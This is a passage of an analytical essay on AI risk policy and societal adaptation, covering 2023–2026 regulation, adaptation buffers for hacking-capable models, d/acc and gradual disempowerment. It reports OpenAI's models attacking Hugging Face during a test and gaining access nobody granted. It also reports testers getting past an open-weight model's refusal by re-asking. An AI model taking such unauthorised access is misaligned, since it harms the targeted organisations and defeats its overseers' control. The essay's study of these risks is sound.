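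Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true. He considers two general remedies, much stronger preventive policing and much stronger global governance. In his most extreme example of policing, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for signs of forbidden activity. For some technologies, such a system would have to be in place before the technology was invented.

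These remedies could enable tyranny. A government that saw everything could crush any opposition, and if it ruled the whole world, no rival states could put pressure on it or take in refugees. Bostrom acknowledges this danger. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable to scenarios like cheap nuclear bombs, and worried about relying too much on governance.

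Training the most advanced AI takes enormous data centers, so for now governments could limit it by inspecting a few companies rather than watching everybody. But inspectors in one country can do nothing about developers in another, so the lack of global governance is a more urgent problem than policing individuals. Policing would become a much bigger problem if many people could run a dangerous model at home.

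### The surge of 2023

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, and tens of thousands of people signed it. In May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. On October 30 President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI safety. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States, China and more than twenty other countries agreed that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Some of the concerned forecasters had already lowered their estimates that spring because policymakers were paying attention.

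On the day the summit opened, Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) that people worried about AI had wrongly assumed an "inattentive humanity". He now expected society to give the problem "something approaching both the attention and diligence it deserves". Governments had reacted while AI was still fairly harmless and had little economic effect, so he expected them to do more as it grew stronger. He thought AI would improve over years, giving people time to study its failures, and that politicians would often listen to experts. He gave a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would require sensible tests for deception in the most powerful models.

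Barnett feared bad rules more than no rules. In 1998, for example, Congress tried to protect copyright by banning people from bypassing digital locks, and some critics believe the ban discouraged security research. Barnett thought regulation was coming anyway, so he wanted advocates to work on its quality.

Barnett's readers raised three objections. Harrison Durland asked how often political talk on this scale had led to action. He feared that governments would delay or weaken their measures and then move on to the next crisis. Greg Colbourn was worried that nobody at Bletchley had proposed a moratorium. Ulrik Horn suggested that years of work by people already worried about AI had helped cause the surge, in which case governments might lose interest if that work stopped. In Barnett's favor, a reader pointed out that Britain's new AI Safety Institute planned to test models for deception before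 anyone had found a clear case of the most dangerous kind.

### What governments repealed, kept and added

Biden's executive order required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office. A president can issue an order much faster than Congress can pass a law, but the next president can revoke it just as fast. Trump's administration kept the US AI Safety Institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Britain also kept its institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute.

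California did more than Congress to add binding rules. Its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 but signed a milder one in September 2025. The new law requires large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law that December. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposal to block state AI laws for up to ten years, but in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

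Elsewhere, the EU's duties for developers began to apply in August 2025, and South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026. International agreement weakened. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement at the Paris summit in February 2025.

Durland was therefore right about the federal government, which dropped its main requirement within 15 months. He was less right about California and Europe, where officials' concern led to laws, though neither has adopted anything like the moratorium Colbourn wanted.

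### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would go well beyond regulation and have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, and that AI would then speed up AI research until it produced systems far more capable than people. A country with such systems could gain a decisive military advantage. He argued that once officials understood this, they would not leave the work to a startup, just as they would not have let one build the atomic bomb. He also argued that private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies. He expected officials to change their minds abruptly, as they had about COVID-19 in early 2020. The government might then work with the companies much as the Pentagon works with its weapons makers, rather than nationalize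 them.

Barnett and Aschenbrenner both expected the government to start taking AI seriously, but the response Aschenbrenner predicted might not reduce the risk, as Bostrom's history of the atomic bomb shows. The physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, and the government responded by building them as quickly as possible. After the war, many of the scientists wanted international control, but by then they had little influence over policy. A government AGI project could give officials the power to slow AI development, or it could put the state's resources behind a race with China.

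### Attention, promises, laws and enforcement in 2026

Barnett was right about attention. In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Surveys suggested that worries about AI and data centers were part of the reason, according to a Financial Times report summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

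Barnett's essay also quoted a story in which an AI model hacks a cluster of computers and the public forgets the attack as quickly as it would an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had objected that people would react more strongly to a new and poorly understood technology that was improving every year. He has been right on this point so far. OpenAI's models hacked a company in July 2026, and four months later the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, was still citing the attack as a reason for global rules.

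Promises from the White House have been less consistent. On September 14 Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, October 2026). In early November he said he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, November 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, November 2026).

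The task force is run by an intelligence chief, which gives some support to Aschenbrenner's expectation that national security would drive the government's response. But private companies still build the most advanced models, and a task force is much less than the government AGI project he forecast. His forecast runs to the end of 2028, so it could still come true.

Some company leaders now want stricter rules than the president does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan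 "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. Sacks has a point, because expensive requirements can keep out smaller competitors. But the waiting period would burden Anthropic too, and Amodei's motives don't determine whether his proposal would work.

People have been quick to use existing law, but against efforts to slow AI development. On September 18 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press, in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026), also reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought that safety work need not wait for one. Even if the suit fails, it could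 discourage companies from agreeing to the kind of coordinated delay that the concerned forecasters thought necessary.

New federal law will probably take longer. On September 24 Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a permanent AI Safety Board and set fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills 2026). The Democrats' victory makes such bills more likely to pass, but Trump can veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

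Enforcement has gone furthest in the EU. Since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what they have changed as a result. Uuk also describes an open letter urging the Commission to go on to evaluate models, impose fines and, if necessary, remove models from the market.

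Questions alone will not stop a dangerous model, and the Commission still depends heavily on the companies for answers. The open letter points out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. The attack on Hugging Face shows why the EU needs this capacity. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the attack from a company's blog post.

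## Will AI spread slowly enough for society to adapt?

Slow regulators would be less of a problem if AI took decades to change how people live and work. The median skeptic in the 2023 study gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed, and some researchers think slow adoption is normal for any technology.

### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They divide the process into stages that move at different speeds. Researchers invent methods, such as large language models, and companies build applications with them. People then adopt the applications, and organizations slowly change how they work to get the full benefit. In their view, a breakthrough in methods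 does little to speed up the later stages.

Electricity barely affected productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make predictions about individuals, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals also have good reason to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

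A made-up example shows why faster research might not matter much. Suppose a new technology takes five years to invent, five to turn into products and twenty to spread. If researchers worked twice as fast, the whole process would take 27.5 years instead of 30.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that AI could not yet do its staff's jobs (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). But spending on AI has grown quickly. Todd (2026) reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025,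 and was growing at a rate of 8-fold a year in early 2026. Some of that growth probably comes from existing customers using AI more heavily, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought was missing in 2024.

### METR's estimate

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speedup.

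The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3, and that METR's estimate was only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. Still, Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

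Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this. METR measured the first of their stages, using tasks with clear answers, and the two had already warned that benchmarks overstate how useful AI is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but lawyers spend much of their time on work that no exam can grade. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, and that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone doubt their view. News about capabilities therefore can't settle whether they are right. Rapid adoption would be better evidence against them, so the revenue figures are a bigger problem for their view than METR's estimate.

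In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor also replied to Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself and superhuman AI arrives within a few years. Alexander thought the main disagreement was about recursive self-improvement, where AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this would not lead to superintelligence, because the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie largely outside the software. They added that researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement anyway. The second claim has held up less well than the first. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

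The two camps have since agreed on some points. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) says that AI would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed a strong form of AGI in the near future, and that governments should watch for a secret explosion in AI capabilities inside a company.

### Harm without wide adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it. But the most worrying deployments might involve very few people. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's tests, so the attack didn't require any other business to adopt the models. AI companies can also use their models to speed up their research long before hospitals or banks are ready to use them.

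The caution that slows hospitals' adoption of AI doesn't apply to criminals. A hospital needs a tool that works nearly every time, but an extortionist can use an unreliable one against thousands of companies and make money if a single attack succeeds. With the most destructive of the hypothetical technologies in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", a single user could devastate civilization.

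Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits on an AI system's power are external, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. A system that became much better at engineering would still need permission to run a power grid. They think keeping AI under control "doesn't even seem particularly hard", and they would rather make society more resilient than take drastic measures such as restricting who may build AI. But this depends on people enforcing those limits, and at Hugging Face, AI systems obtained access that nobody had given them.

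Slow adoption would therefore protect jobs and institutions from sudden change better than it would protect people from attacks or from a system that escapes control.

### How societies can adapt

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that dangerous capabilities will spread. A harmful capability goes through five steps: someone develops it, it spreads to users, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Capability control acts on the first two steps, and adaptation acts on the other three. Speed limits are an example of adaptation because they helped reduce pedestrian deaths without stopping anyone from buying a car.

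The table shows how the three types of adaptation might work against two threats.

| Type | Aim | Fraudulent emails written by AI | AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Make harmful use harder or more costly | Keep staff names and contact details private | International agreements on bringing attackers to justice |
| Defense | Stop the use from causing harm | Train staff to spot the emails and limit access to sensitive files | Use AI to strengthen defenses and share information about attacks |
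| Remedy | Limit the damage afterwards | Plant false documents among the real ones | Keep backup systems and plan rapid repairs |

Bernardi and colleagues want adaptation to complement capability control, which they expect to become less effective as AI gets cheaper. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained models with more computing power than GPT-3. Overseeing thousands of small developers would be impractical and intrusive. Capability control also blocks good uses. Removing a model's knowledge of virology to keep it from helping terrorists, for example, would also keep it from helping doctors.

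Adaptation is a repeating cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, choose a response, and carry it out. A society is resilient if it can do this well. Each step takes time, and even the first is hard. When METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, it agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). If a company can be unsure whether its own models have crossed a threshold, hospitals, banks and local governments will find it even harder to know when they need to act.

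### Claude Mythos, PHP and the adaptation buffer

Anthropic used capability control to give society time to adapt to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that was unusually good at hacking. On April 7, 2026, it announced that only selected organizations would get the model, which they could use to find and fix flaws in their software. Ho (2026) concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was less clear.

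Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and a former board member of OpenAI, calls the time between when a capability first appears and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argued that nobody could keep a dangerous capability scarce for long, so people should use the buffer to prepare.

For hacking, the buffer lasts roughly until an open-weight model catches up with the frontier. Anyone can download such a model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can never withdraw it. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused to help with a hacking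 task, but the testers got around this by asking again. In October, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, was six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

Six to seven months from April 7 is October or early November. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert thought the buffer had ended sooner. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he quoted his own article from a few weeks earlier, which said that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and had been available for over a month. That would make the buffer about five months.

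The buffer was long enough for defenders to make some important discoveries. On October 21 the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). The fixes came six and a half months after Anthropic restricted Mythos, so defenders were still fixing critical flaws in some of the world's most widely used software at about the time the buffer ran out.

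Once a fix is public, defenders have much less time, because attackers can study it to find the flaw. TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) that word of the PHP flaws leaked early, and that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) reported that attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers by October 26, but that there were no reports of mass exploitation.

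AI shortens this second deadline. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, Lee (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*. A six-month buffer gives experts time to look for flaws, but it doesn't help the owner of a small website who takes three weeks to install an update.

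Before the PHP flaws became public, Lambert argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April. Afterwards he largely stood by this, but admitted that he was nervous and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of turbulence. The absence of mass attacks in October supports him, but it can't show what would have happened in April, because defenders had the extra months to prepare.

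Other capabilities might leave less time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates that the best open-weight model was only 93 days behind on general tests in early December. Software is also unusually easy to repair, since developers can send a fix around the world in minutes. If AI made it much easier to create a pandemic, six months would be too short, since even the Covid-19 vaccines took longer. And if AI progress has doubled in speed, defenders will face about twice as many new capabilities each year, even if the buffer for each one stays the same.

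### Defensive technology and open competition

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to make adaptation easier by changing which technologies people build. *My techno-optimism* (2023) calls this "d/acc", where "d" stands mainly for "defensive" and "acc" for "acceleration". People would speed up work on technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as better air filters, tests that detect new diseases in sewage, and software that is much harder to hack. Buterin also wants these protections to be decentralized. If buildings had air that rarely spread disease, governments would have less reason to watch everyone who might create a virus.

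This is an attractive alternative to the surveillance that Bostrom considered, but many technologies help both attackers and defenders. The models that found the PHP flaws for defenders could have found them for criminals. A more serious problem is that no filter or secure operating system can reliably stop an AI that can out-think the people who designed those defenses. Buterin accepts much of this. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he wrote that defensive technology might not be enough if superintelligence were only a few years away. As a last resort, he suggested giving the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. This would be capability control on a global scale, and governments would have to agree on the mechanism and install it before they needed it.

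Accelerationists put more trust in markets. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that large companies, startups and open-source developers should all be free to build AI as fast as they can. He also argued that governments should work with them to use AI for defense, and should not let a few large companies use safety rules to shut out competitors. This approach has partly worked in software security, where companies are willing to pay for protection and open-weight models give defenders cheap tools.

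Markets are much worse at preventing rare disasters, because a company that gambles keeps the profits while everyone shares the risk, as the concerned forecasters argued. Competition also corrects products mainly after they fail, which works for faulty browsers because the company can fix the next version. Andreessen responds to worries about extinction by arguing that AI is a machine with no desires, so it will not decide to kill anyone. Even if that is true, the attack on Hugging Face shows that a system can do serious harm while carrying out the task it was given. His warning about large companies is a good reason to write safety rules carefully, but it isn't evidence that competition would make up for having no rules.

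### Gradual disempowerment

Slow adoption may not be as good for society as it has looked so far. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labor market in 2035, but that AI could still change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) go further in *Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that AI could permanently take power away from humanity even if its capabilities never jump suddenly and no AI system plots to do so.

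They argue that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately control them, through means such as voting, strikes and boycotts, and partly because institutions need people. Wages make up about 60% of the US economy and consumer spending about 70%, so companies have to attract workers and please customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.

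If AI does most of the work, these sources of influence weaken together:

- Strikes lose their force when a company can replace the strikers with AI.
- People who no longer earn wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want.
- A government that lives on taxes from AI companies depends less on its citizens and has less reason to listen to them. People might still vote, but officials would lose less by ignoring the result.

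Each change makes the others harder to resist. Voters could ask the government to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would have more money to lobby against these protections. People might stay comfortable but lose any real say over the future or, in a worse outcome, AI-run businesses might outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities.

This threat is different from a government reacting too slowly. Decades of gradual change would give institutions time to respond, but might make them less willing to. There might also be no warning shot, because the economy would be growing and each decision to replace a person with AI would look sensible.

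When the paper appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, doubted that this could happen if developers found a cheap way to make each AI system do what its user intended, because people could then ask their AI systems how to protect their interests and have the systems act for them. He was more worried that a small group would use AI to seize power. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI.

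Kulveit and colleagues anticipated both replies. They argue that making individual systems obedient is not enough, because competition would reward whoever handed over the most control. A company that insisted on human supervision would be slower than a rival that did not. This seems right for lightly regulated markets, but governments can require every competitor to keep people in charge, as they already require two pilots on most airliners. They would have to pass such rules while voters still had the power to demand them, and the rules would work poorly if other countries did not adopt them.

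History is only a partial test of the theory, because no government has yet been able to do without its citizens' work, taxes and military service all at once. Many governments that rely on oil money are undemocratic, which fits the theory. Norway has stayed democratic despite its oil, but it was a democracy before it found any, and it still needs its citizens for all three.
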